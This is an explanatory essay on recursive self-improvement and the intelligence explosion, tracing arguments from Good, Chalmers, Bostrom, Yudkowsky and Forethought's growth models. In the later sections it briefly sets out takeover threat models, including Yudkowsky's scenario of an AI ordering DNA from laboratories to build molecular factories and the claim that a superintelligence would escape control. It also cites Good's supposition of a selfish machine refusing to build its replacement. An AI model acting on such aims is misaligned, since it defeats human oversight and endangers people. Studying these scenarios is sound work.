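# Could Self-Improving AI Become a Creator God? The Technological Singularity, Its Speed and Its Limits

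## The argument that machines can build ever smarter machines

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict. Most accounts of how this might happen rely on recursive self-improvement, in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build better AI, which helps to build still better AI, with or without people taking part. If this loop raised AI capabilities far faster than human-led research would, it would be an intelligence explosion. The expected result is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks.

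The idea that machines could build ever smarter machines dates from the first two decades of electronic computing, when getting a machine to play draughts was an achievement. For a long time, it was discussed mostly by science fiction writers, futurists and a few philosophers. It is now partly a reality. Developers already use AI to help write the code of new AI systems and to run experiments on them, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some people who expect this self-improvement to go far think it will end in something godlike, meaning a machine that is close to all-knowing or all-powerful, or that can create worlds, though the original argument was much more modest.

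### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

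The argument gets much of its force from defining the machine as one that beats everyone at every intellectual activity, including machine design. Anyone who accepts that such a machine could exist must therefore accept that it would design machines better than people do. But this doesn't guarantee that it could design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers closes this gap when he restates the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that a machine more intelligent than people can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, it is no more intelligent than the best machine they can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

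Ord points out that the argument still has a hidden premise, that the process must repeat. The first AI must create a second and the second a third, each better than the last at AI research in particular. Chalmers's repair also guarantees only that each machine is better than the last by *some* amount. A series can rise at every step and still never pass a certain level, because the steps can keep getting smaller. Good asserted that there would be an explosion but gave no argument for the size of the steps.

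An earlier version of Good's argument, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), starts from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought that one could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and a footnote suggests that a brain above a certain size might face insuperable problems of organisation. But Good thought it "odds on" that there is no ceiling, and preferred bodily explanations for human limits, such as that a bigger head would make people top-heavy. If a selfish machine refused to design its own replacement, Good proposed letting it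 improve itself, for example by growing larger.

Good's dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the earlier paper, and in the later one he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. He was much closer about the method, guessing that the machine would be a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, trained partly by positive and negative reinforcement.

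### Turing's pile and von Neumann's threshold

One of the older ideas behind Good's appears in Turing (1950), in a reply to an objection dating back to Ada Lovelace that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. Alan Turing compared minds with an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. If the pile is below a critical size, the disturbance caused by a neutron from outside dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put into one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and turn a single idea into a whole theory. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He left the question open and described such passages as "recitations tending to produce belief", not as convincing arguments.

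Turing's comparison is about ideas producing more ideas inside one mind, not machines building other machines. Like Good's argument, it involves a threshold, since the outcome depends on whether each event sets off more or less than one further event of the same kind. By 1951 Turing had gone further and expected thinking machines to soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas).

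The idea of machines that build machines comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who described them in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His imagined automaton sits in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers. One component builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and another copies the instructions. A control mechanism has the first component build the new machine and the second copy the instructions, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe the automaton itself, it reproduces.

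Von Neumann concluded that an automaton below a certain level of complication can only produce automata simpler than itself, while one above that level can reproduce itself or even construct something more complicated. A maker therefore doesn't have to be more complex than what it makes, contrary to intuition. The extra complexity comes from the instructions, which have to grow with the thing they describe. Von Neumann's automata can't write better instructions; they can only alter them at random, which is usually lethal. Good's machine would be able to write better instructions itself.

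### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers wanted a version exact enough that an opponent would have to say which step fails. It uses three grades. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People will create AI, within centuries.
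2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, or a little later.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

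Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether people create AI by a method they can easily improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not yield cleverer babies. Similarly, emulating a brain more faithfully does not make it cleverer. Programs and learning algorithms, however, almost always leave room for improvement.

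The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the gains compound. Chalmers suggests a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. At 10% a generation, reaching it would take 49 generations, so the thesis has to hold for many generations but not forever.

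Chalmers says the premise could fail if intelligence has an upper limit close by, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. In that last case, the infinite series of gains produces a machine only about 21% more intelligent than the first. In defense of the premise, Chalmers argues that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average human is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designs nothing of importance. This is thin support, because it is a single comparison, Turing built on other people's mathematics, and a computer of the 1940s was not a more intelligent designer than Turing. David Thorstad attacks the case for the premise at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural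 obstacle, but expects that if anything stops the explosion, it is more likely to be motivation, because people or the AI+ systems themselves may decide against building successors.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, used it for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our old models must be discarded". He listed four ways this could happen: computers become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks do so together with their users, interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent, or biology improves the human mind. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

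Vinge reasoned by analogy. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can run a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations much faster still would bring a future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Vinge said science fiction writers were the first to notice this prospect, because their most careful extrapolations kept ending at "an opaque wall across the future". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported an earlier conversation in which von Neumann spoke of "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary technological progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

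A mathematical singularity, by contrast, is a point in time at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes them two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so in the model computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year.

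Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. The usual reading is that the model stops matching reality before the date at which it reaches infinity. Vinge's singularity does not require infinite growth, since a finite rise could be enough to make every forecast fail. Chalmers uses "singularity" in a middle sense, to mean an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

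### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of the loop start from one equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

A is the AI's capability, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the growth exponent, which determines how strongly current capability contributes to further progress.

If r is 0, the feedback has no effect, and capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is below 0, progress slows as the AI improves. If r is between 0 and 1, the AI speeds up its own improvement, but each doubling of capability takes longer than the last. When r is one half, for example, each takes about 1.4 times as long. If r is 1, doublings come at equal intervals, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so the intervals add up to a finite total and the curve reaches a mathematical singularity. This happens in Solomonoff's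 example, where r is 2.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, taken alone, gives only exponential growth. If every generation improves on the last by the same percentage and takes the same time to build, r is 1. For growth to be faster, the percentage must rise or the build time must fall from one generation to the next. Ord argues that growth to infinity is harder to achieve than this equation implies.

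The exponent also depends on how one measures A. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers similarly concedes that wherever the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure. An estimate of r therefore means little without a definition of A.

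### Five separate claims

Good's argument leads to a godlike machine only if five claims are true, and none of them implies the next.

- Repetition: AI can build better AI, which can build better AI again, over many rounds.
- Speed: the rounds raise capability far faster than human-led research would.
- Height: the rise continues to a level far above any human or group of experts.
- Power: intelligence at that level brings control over the world.
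- Divinity: a being with such intelligence and power counts as a god.

An AI that improves itself quickly and repeatedly may still reach only a limited level of capability. Suppose that each round of improvement takes a month. The first round doubles the AI's capability, the second adds 50%, the third adds 25%, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. After four months the AI is more than four times as capable as it was at the start. After a year it is about 4.8 times as capable, and it will never reach five times, however many rounds follow. Ord sketches a less artificial path of the same kind, in which AI shortens each round until progress runs at machine speed, continues at that pace for a while, and then levels off as the room for improvement runs out. The speed of progress does not determine the level at which it stops. Vinge similarly doubted that a dog's mind, run at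 very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight.

The step to power is open to a similar doubt. Chalmers observes that the ability that improves itself might be fairly narrow, such as programming, and that other abilities would improve only to the extent that they correlate with it. The ability to wage war or make peace might not improve. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make any intelligence explosion interesting, but calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

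Writers have compared self-improving machines to gods from the start, usually half in jest. Good expected that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image", using the term for the god whom ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot. Three years earlier, Good had remarked that the machines would fill that role if their suggestions were sensible and came in suitably impressive boxes. The philosopher Eric Steinhart takes the idea more literally in *The Singularity* (2012), which applies recursive self-improvement to gods. A minimal god designs a slightly greater one, which designs a greater one again, and every god in the series creates its own universe. Steinhart calls the scheme atheistic. Every god has a superior, just as every number has a larger one, so the series never includes the maximally perfect being of traditional theism.

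## The case for a fast rise to near-unlimited power

Good predicted an intelligence explosion but didn't argue for how large each improvement would be. The two writers who did most to fill that gap are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Both take seriously the possibility that the takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, could last only months, days or even less. It might end with a machine more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Such a machine would be close to all-powerful by human standards, though neither writer claims that its power would be unlimited.

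### Can a machine surpass its maker?

The case requires that people can build something better than themselves, and an old philosophical principle seems to rule this out. In the third of the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), René Descartes holds that there must be at least as much reality in the "efficient and total cause" as in its effect, so the more perfect can never come from the less perfect. He used this principle to argue that God exists, reasoning that people have an idea of an infinite, all-knowing and all-powerful being, that nothing finite could have produced this idea, and that the being itself must therefore have put it there. By the same reasoning, no human could produce a superhuman machine.

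In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. He answered that it can, if it can use information from its own experience. The true designer is then the explicit designer "together with the environment", according to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers.

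A later paper in the same chapter explains where the gain comes from. For Ashby, solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many possible ones. Any random source will eventually produce every candidate, so the hard part is selection, and a person can delegate most of it. Someone who decides which of two plumbers to call makes a one-bit choice, and the secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit choice. Similarly, a stoker who shovels coal keeps a whole factory running without breaking the law of conservation of energy.

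AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, comes close to the machine Ashby had in mind. Its designers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It played millions of games against itself, adjusted its neural network according to the results, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world at the time. Its designers could not play nearly that well. Descartes's principle still holds only if the "total" cause includes the designers, the rules, the hardware and the millions of practice games. Together these may well contain as much as the effect, but then the principle no longer rules out people building something better than themselves.

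AlphaZero also somewhat weakens Ashby's reply, because its environment gave it hardly any information. It played only against itself, and it gained its skill by working out the consequences of the rules of chess, which already determine which positions are won. This supports the idea that machines could improve themselves, since it shows that a machine can sometimes get better without learning much from the outside world.

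A harder test came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. By Alpöge's account, the human mostly directed the work. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting and steered the search toward the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then took the lead, using a branch of number theory in which Alpöge admits to little mastery. Alpöge released the proof as computer-checkable code before being able to explain all of it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that independent checks of all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, finished without errors. A version of about 76,000 lines, posted five days after the original,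 also passed.

Descartes could reply that the total cause includes the centuries of human mathematics Claude had learned from. But human mathematicians had access to the same mathematics, and none of them found a proof in 167 years. According to Anthropic, Claude also failed to resolve the hypothesis on an earlier attempt in August, though it produced a lesser result as a by-product.

So people can make something that surpasses them, even at very hard intellectual work. An intelligence explosion also requires the machine to surpass people at building AI. Chess and formal proof are unusually favorable fields for machines because the rules of chess determine the winner and a computer can check every step of a proof. But to find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it.

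### Bostrom's formula for speed

Bostrom's answer to how fast a machine would improve is a fraction. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to do so. Progress speeds up if optimization power rises or recalcitrance falls. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

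Optimization power is likely to rise for two reasons. A project that approaches human-level AI attracts money and researchers, and later the system itself begins to do the work. Once the system does most of the work, every gain in its intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain. Human effort alone has already been growing quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts the yearly growth at about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms. Together, these multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for how well the algorithms use it) by roughly ten each year.

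Recalcitrance might fall if easy improvements are available when AI reaches human level. Bostrom's examples are overhangs, stocks of a resource that a new system could use at once. With a hardware overhang, the world already has far more computers than the first human-level program needs, so its owners can quickly run it on a much larger scale. With a content overhang, a machine that learns to read well can take in whole libraries. Both looked more promising in 2014 than they do now, because developers have since used up much of both stocks by training models on much of the public internet and running them in enormous data centers.

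Bostrom's formula also shows how the growth exponent r depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the AI does all the work, so that optimization power is proportional to its capability A, and suppose recalcitrance is proportional to A^p. Dividing optimization power by recalcitrance gives a rate of improvement proportional to A^(1 − p), so r equals 1 − p. If recalcitrance stays constant, p is 0, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as A rises, p is negative, r is above 1 and the model reaches a mathematical singularity. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to A, p is 1, r is 0 and capability grows only linearly, even though the AI's effort keeps increasing.

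The argument therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes, and the formula is little help with that. Bostrom gives no unit of intelligence, so nobody can measure recalcitrance separately from the speed of progress it is meant to explain, and evidence about it has to come from somewhere else.

### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky (2013) asks in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* how large a return a mind would get from reinvesting its gains in its own improvement. He looks for evidence in the process that produced human intelligence.

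The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Its overall anatomy is much the same, apart from a larger prefrontal cortex and an unknown number of small adjustments. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, so a fairly modest change in the brain came with an enormous change in what the species could achieve.

The pace of human evolution matters even more to the argument. If each gain in intelligence were ten times as hard as the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. By Yudkowsky's rough dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, from *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. He reads the fossil record as showing that brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

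Brains also came to use more energy over this period, and the human brain now uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worthwhile, a more efficient brain design would have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy, just as people whose rooms are bright enough save money when they buy efficient bulbs. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better designs made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

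Natural selection achieved all this without foresight and with great waste. By a standard formula, a new mutation that gives its bearers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. If it succeeds, spreading through half a million individuals takes about 875 generations. Engineers can hold a whole design in mind and change several parts at once, so Yudkowsky expects them to make the same progress more easily.

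The last step is to "fold in" the curve. A roughly steady outside pressure improved the brain during evolution, but a self-improving AI's own ability drives its improvement, so it improves faster as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind working without outside help will either stall, because it is too weak to make improvements that matter, or break through into accelerating improvement, and that the range between these outcomes "need not be wide".

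The argument counts against the simplest pessimistic view, that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power. A brain four times as large was enough to reach human intelligence. The argument is a weaker guide to what comes after human level.

One objection is that selection on brains probably intensified as early humans came to live by their wits. If so, each gain may have taken more selection pressure than the last, and the steady curve would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that mutations with very small advantages mostly die out, so the return on each successful one can't have dropped very far. But the advantage here is reproductive success, and a mutation might win its bearer many more mates while adding little to general intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection leaves some room for this.

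Another objection is that no single brain could have reached the Moon without the knowledge that billions of people built up over centuries through language and writing, and a species might get that gain only once. Yudkowsky answers that humans may have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they still can't transfer a complete skill from one head to another. Nobody has evidence on how much a further step of that kind would bring. Today's AI systems already have humanity's written knowledge in their training data, so they can't get the same gain again.

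AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors, under human direction, and they have neither stalled nor broken through, the two outcomes Yudkowsky predicted. He could fairly answer that his prediction concerned a mind working alone. Even so, the whole industry now works between those two extremes. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length, similarly expects growth to stay spread across the economy.

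### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In Solomonoff's 1985 example, computer speed keeps doubling, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Genewein and colleagues credit this example as the first discussion of such growth from AI self-improvement.

Each doubling after the first uses up half of the time that remained, so nearly all the growth comes at the very end:

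| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Time left before the four years are up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 1.4 days |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 2 minutes |

At the end of the third year, computers would be four times as fast as at the start, which is unremarkable by the industry's standards. Anyone who waited for stronger evidence would have little time left to act on it.

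In this model, each doubling of speed takes the same amount of research, equal to two years' work at the original speed, so the machines finish each one sooner than the last. Growth can still accelerate if the research gets somewhat harder. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, each interval is three quarters as long as the one before, and the whole series of doublings takes eight years. If each takes twice as much work, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and doublings arrive every two years indefinitely. If the work grows faster than that, the doublings slow down.

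The model also leaves out steps that take a fixed time. A single step that can't be shortened, such as building a chip factory, would keep the intervals from shrinking toward zero. Yudkowsky recognizes this and expects a self-improving AI to avoid such steps. If the AI could gain 0.1% in an hour by rewriting its software, and could repeat that all year, the gains would compound to more than 6,000-fold, far more than a hundredfold gain from a step that takes the whole year. The AI would therefore rewrite its software first and leave chip factories for later.

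Yudkowsky illustrates how much the delay matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks AI could resemble this faster case, with returns well above the threshold and hardly any delay before the AI reinvests them.

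### The advantages of digital minds

A machine that merely equaled a good human researcher would still have several advantages over one.

- **Copying.** A human expert takes decades to train, and the next one has to start from nothing. Developers can run a trained AI in as many copies as their hardware allows. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could replace each AI instance running today with more instances than there are people.
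- **Speed.** A neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing, while a processor performs billions of operations a second. The comparison flatters the machine, since a large AI model needs an immense number of operations to produce one word. But the gain is real. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-driven conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.
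- **Shared learning.** People pass on what they know slowly, through speech and writing. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of "mutually telepathic Einsteins" who hand over complete skills. Current systems mostly exchange text, like people, though developers can train a new model on what many copies of an old one have done.
- **Size and redesign.** Nobody can hire a researcher with three times the usual brain. An AI can move to larger hardware, and it or its developers can change the algorithms it runs on.

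Yudkowsky thinks more minds help least, larger or faster minds help more, and better-designed minds help most. Ten people working for ten years usually achieve more than a hundred people working for one, and no number of chimpanzees could match the intellectual output of one human. If this ranking is right, forecasts that treat AI as a supply of extra workers will be too low.

Yudkowsky adds that humanity is a weaker competitor than one would expect from its size. Most people aren't scientists, most scientists aren't working on any given problem at any moment, and they spend much of their effort relearning what others already know. A single well-funded project might therefore be able to match the thinking that civilization applies to one problem. Yudkowsky illustrates how poorly people pool their abilities with the chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won against "The World",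 a team that chose its moves by public vote. But such voting is a poor model of how science works, and scientists divide their labor much better than that.

### What the case takes for granted

Yudkowsky explicitly states the assumptions behind this kind of takeoff. The AI must make major gains by being a better computer scientist than its inventors, using computing power it already has or can quickly rent. It must also be able to keep reinvesting those gains until it is far ahead of people.

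In support of the last of these, Yudkowsky notes that human minds are badly designed for many tasks (most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads). There is also no known reason why intelligence should suddenly become much harder to build just above the human level. Both points are reasonable, but a self-improving AI could level off without any sudden barrier if each gain were somewhat harder to achieve than the one before. This could happen anywhere between the human level and the point where the AI is beyond competition.

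The case also depends on intelligence converting quickly into physical capability. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI learns to predict how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses the proteins they make to build molecular factories, which build faster computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, but it was a specialized program and has not led to molecular factories. A general intelligence might do more with the same ability, but protein prediction, the threshold Yudkowsky chose as an example, has turned out to be an important but ordinary scientific advance.

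The current form of the case puts less weight on speed. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The book's description at the bookseller Schweitzer Online says that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that a superintelligence "would crush us" if it came to a fight. This argument requires AI to rise well above human ability, but the rise could take years. It also requires a premise about what AIs will want, which can't be derived from a growth model. Bostrom has a related fear that the first project to succeed could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. That does depend on speed,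 because rivals have time to catch up if the leader advances slowly.

None of these writers' arguments requires the rise to be unlimited. Yudkowsky regards growth beyond molecular technology as mostly irrelevant to policy, since by then the AI would already be stronger than everyone else. Genewein and colleagues think progress could continue far past the human level, but warn that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might never cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. Yudkowsky posed the size of the returns, and so the steepness of the rise, as an open problem, and thought the evidence gave only a rough direction, "way up".

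## The case for a rapid but limited acceleration

Since Yudkowsky wrote, several researchers have tried to estimate the returns to self-improvement from the recent history of AI and computer science. Among them are Tom Davidson, Tom Houlden, Daniel Eth and the philosopher William MacAskill, who have published much of this work through the research organization Forethought. They think that once AI can do all AI research, it could plausibly fit years of ordinary progress into months. They expect progress to level off after that, as the possible improvements run out. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects a takeoff of months or a few years, though its timings differ from theirs.

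The scenario they study most closely is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the algorithms, training data and other software behind AI while the stock of chips stays the same. This is the fastest route because it doesn't require building a factory first.

### The research-growth model

The model comes from the economics of innovation. Applied to AI software, it starts from this equation:

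rate of improvement = k × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of the software, R is the research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that λ is about 0.6, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

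The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage falls as the software gets better, because the team has already made the easier improvements. With a β of 0.25, for example, it falls by about 16% each time the software doubles in quality.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers is the available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies. Compute is constant here, so R is proportional to A, and A can take its place in the equation:

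rate of improvement ∝ A^λ × A^(1 − β) = A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation again, with growth exponent r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if each improvement supplies more than enough extra researchers to offset the extra difficulty of the next one.

If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, for example, r is 1.1, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. After ten doublings, a doubling takes half as long as at the start. If β is 0.6 instead, r is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% more time, and after ten doublings a doubling takes twice as long. In both cases the software is about a thousand times better after ten doublings, so even a loop that is slowing down can produce large improvements.

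Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the letter r for a different quantity, the ratio λ/β. This is the return to research, the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. To convert it to the growth exponent, one also needs λ:

growth exponent = 1 + λ × (1 − 1 / return to research)

A return above 1 gives a growth exponent above 1, so either number can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. For a given return, more crowding makes the acceleration weaker. With no crowding (λ = 1), a return of 3 gives a growth exponent of 1.67, and each doubling takes 37% less time than the last. With more crowding (λ = 0.3), the same return gives an exponent of 1.2, and each doubling takes only 13% less time.

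### Estimating the return from past research

The return to research is useful because one can estimate it while people still do the research, by comparing how fast their effort grows with how fast the results improve. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to a study of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train a program to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated a return of 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4.

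Epoch's estimates for other kinds of software vary widely:

- 0.8 for computer chess.
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under constraints.
- 1.6 for how little data a program needs to learn by trial and error.
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for the return on AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. They set it higher than most of these figures because efficiency measures miss improvements that give AI new abilities. Davidson had earlier estimated a higher return for computer hardware, about 5 to 7, but that also includes gains from factory experience and larger production runs.

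Davidson and Houlden begin with the 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it step by step for the conditions of a software intelligence explosion:

| Reason for the adjustment | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after training, such as fine-tuning, add more | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
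| Researchers no longer get ever larger machines, which open up new methods | 1.7 |
| Earlier research has already used up some of the room for improvement | 1.2 |

They put the return between 0.4 and 3.6, and the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%. The adjustments rest largely on judgment, and several are big enough to change the answer. Without the doubling for capability, the estimated return would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Without the reduction for larger machines, the estimate would be about 2.1. So past data make acceleration plausible but don't show that it is likely.

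The estimates also come from a period when researchers had more compute every year, and perhaps that growth caused much of the progress. Eth and Davidson reply that better software makes each experiment need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from test runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. This reply holds only while small experiments remain informative, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that useful experiments may have to grow as AI systems do.

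All these figures describe a future in which AI does the whole job. Today's self-improvement loop is still too weak to sustain itself, according to a calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

### How large the jump would be

Full automation would begin with a sudden increase in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much thinking but the same compute for experiments, which research also needs. They therefore give thinking only half the weight in research output, which lowers the effective λ from 0.6 to 0.3. The faster thinking speeds up progress by a factor of 5.5 (30^0.5), and the larger number of researchers by a factor of 2.8 (30^0.3), or about 15 together. Surveys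 of AI researchers suggest factors of 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

The model also needs a ceiling on software progress, because any return above 1 would otherwise make progress infinite in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first AI that can automate all AI research. The first 2 to 6 would bring AI training up to the efficiency of human learning. The other 4 to 10 would come from improvements on the human brain, such as better learning material and freedom from biological constraints. In the model, the return to research falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress starts to slow once the return drops below 1, long before the software reaches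 the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with different values for the inputs. They measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace:

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

For scale, about three years separated GPT-2, an early language model that could barely stay on topic, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a model that reasons through problems before answering. Recent progress has come about equally from better software and more compute. Because the model of AI progress used here holds compute constant, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

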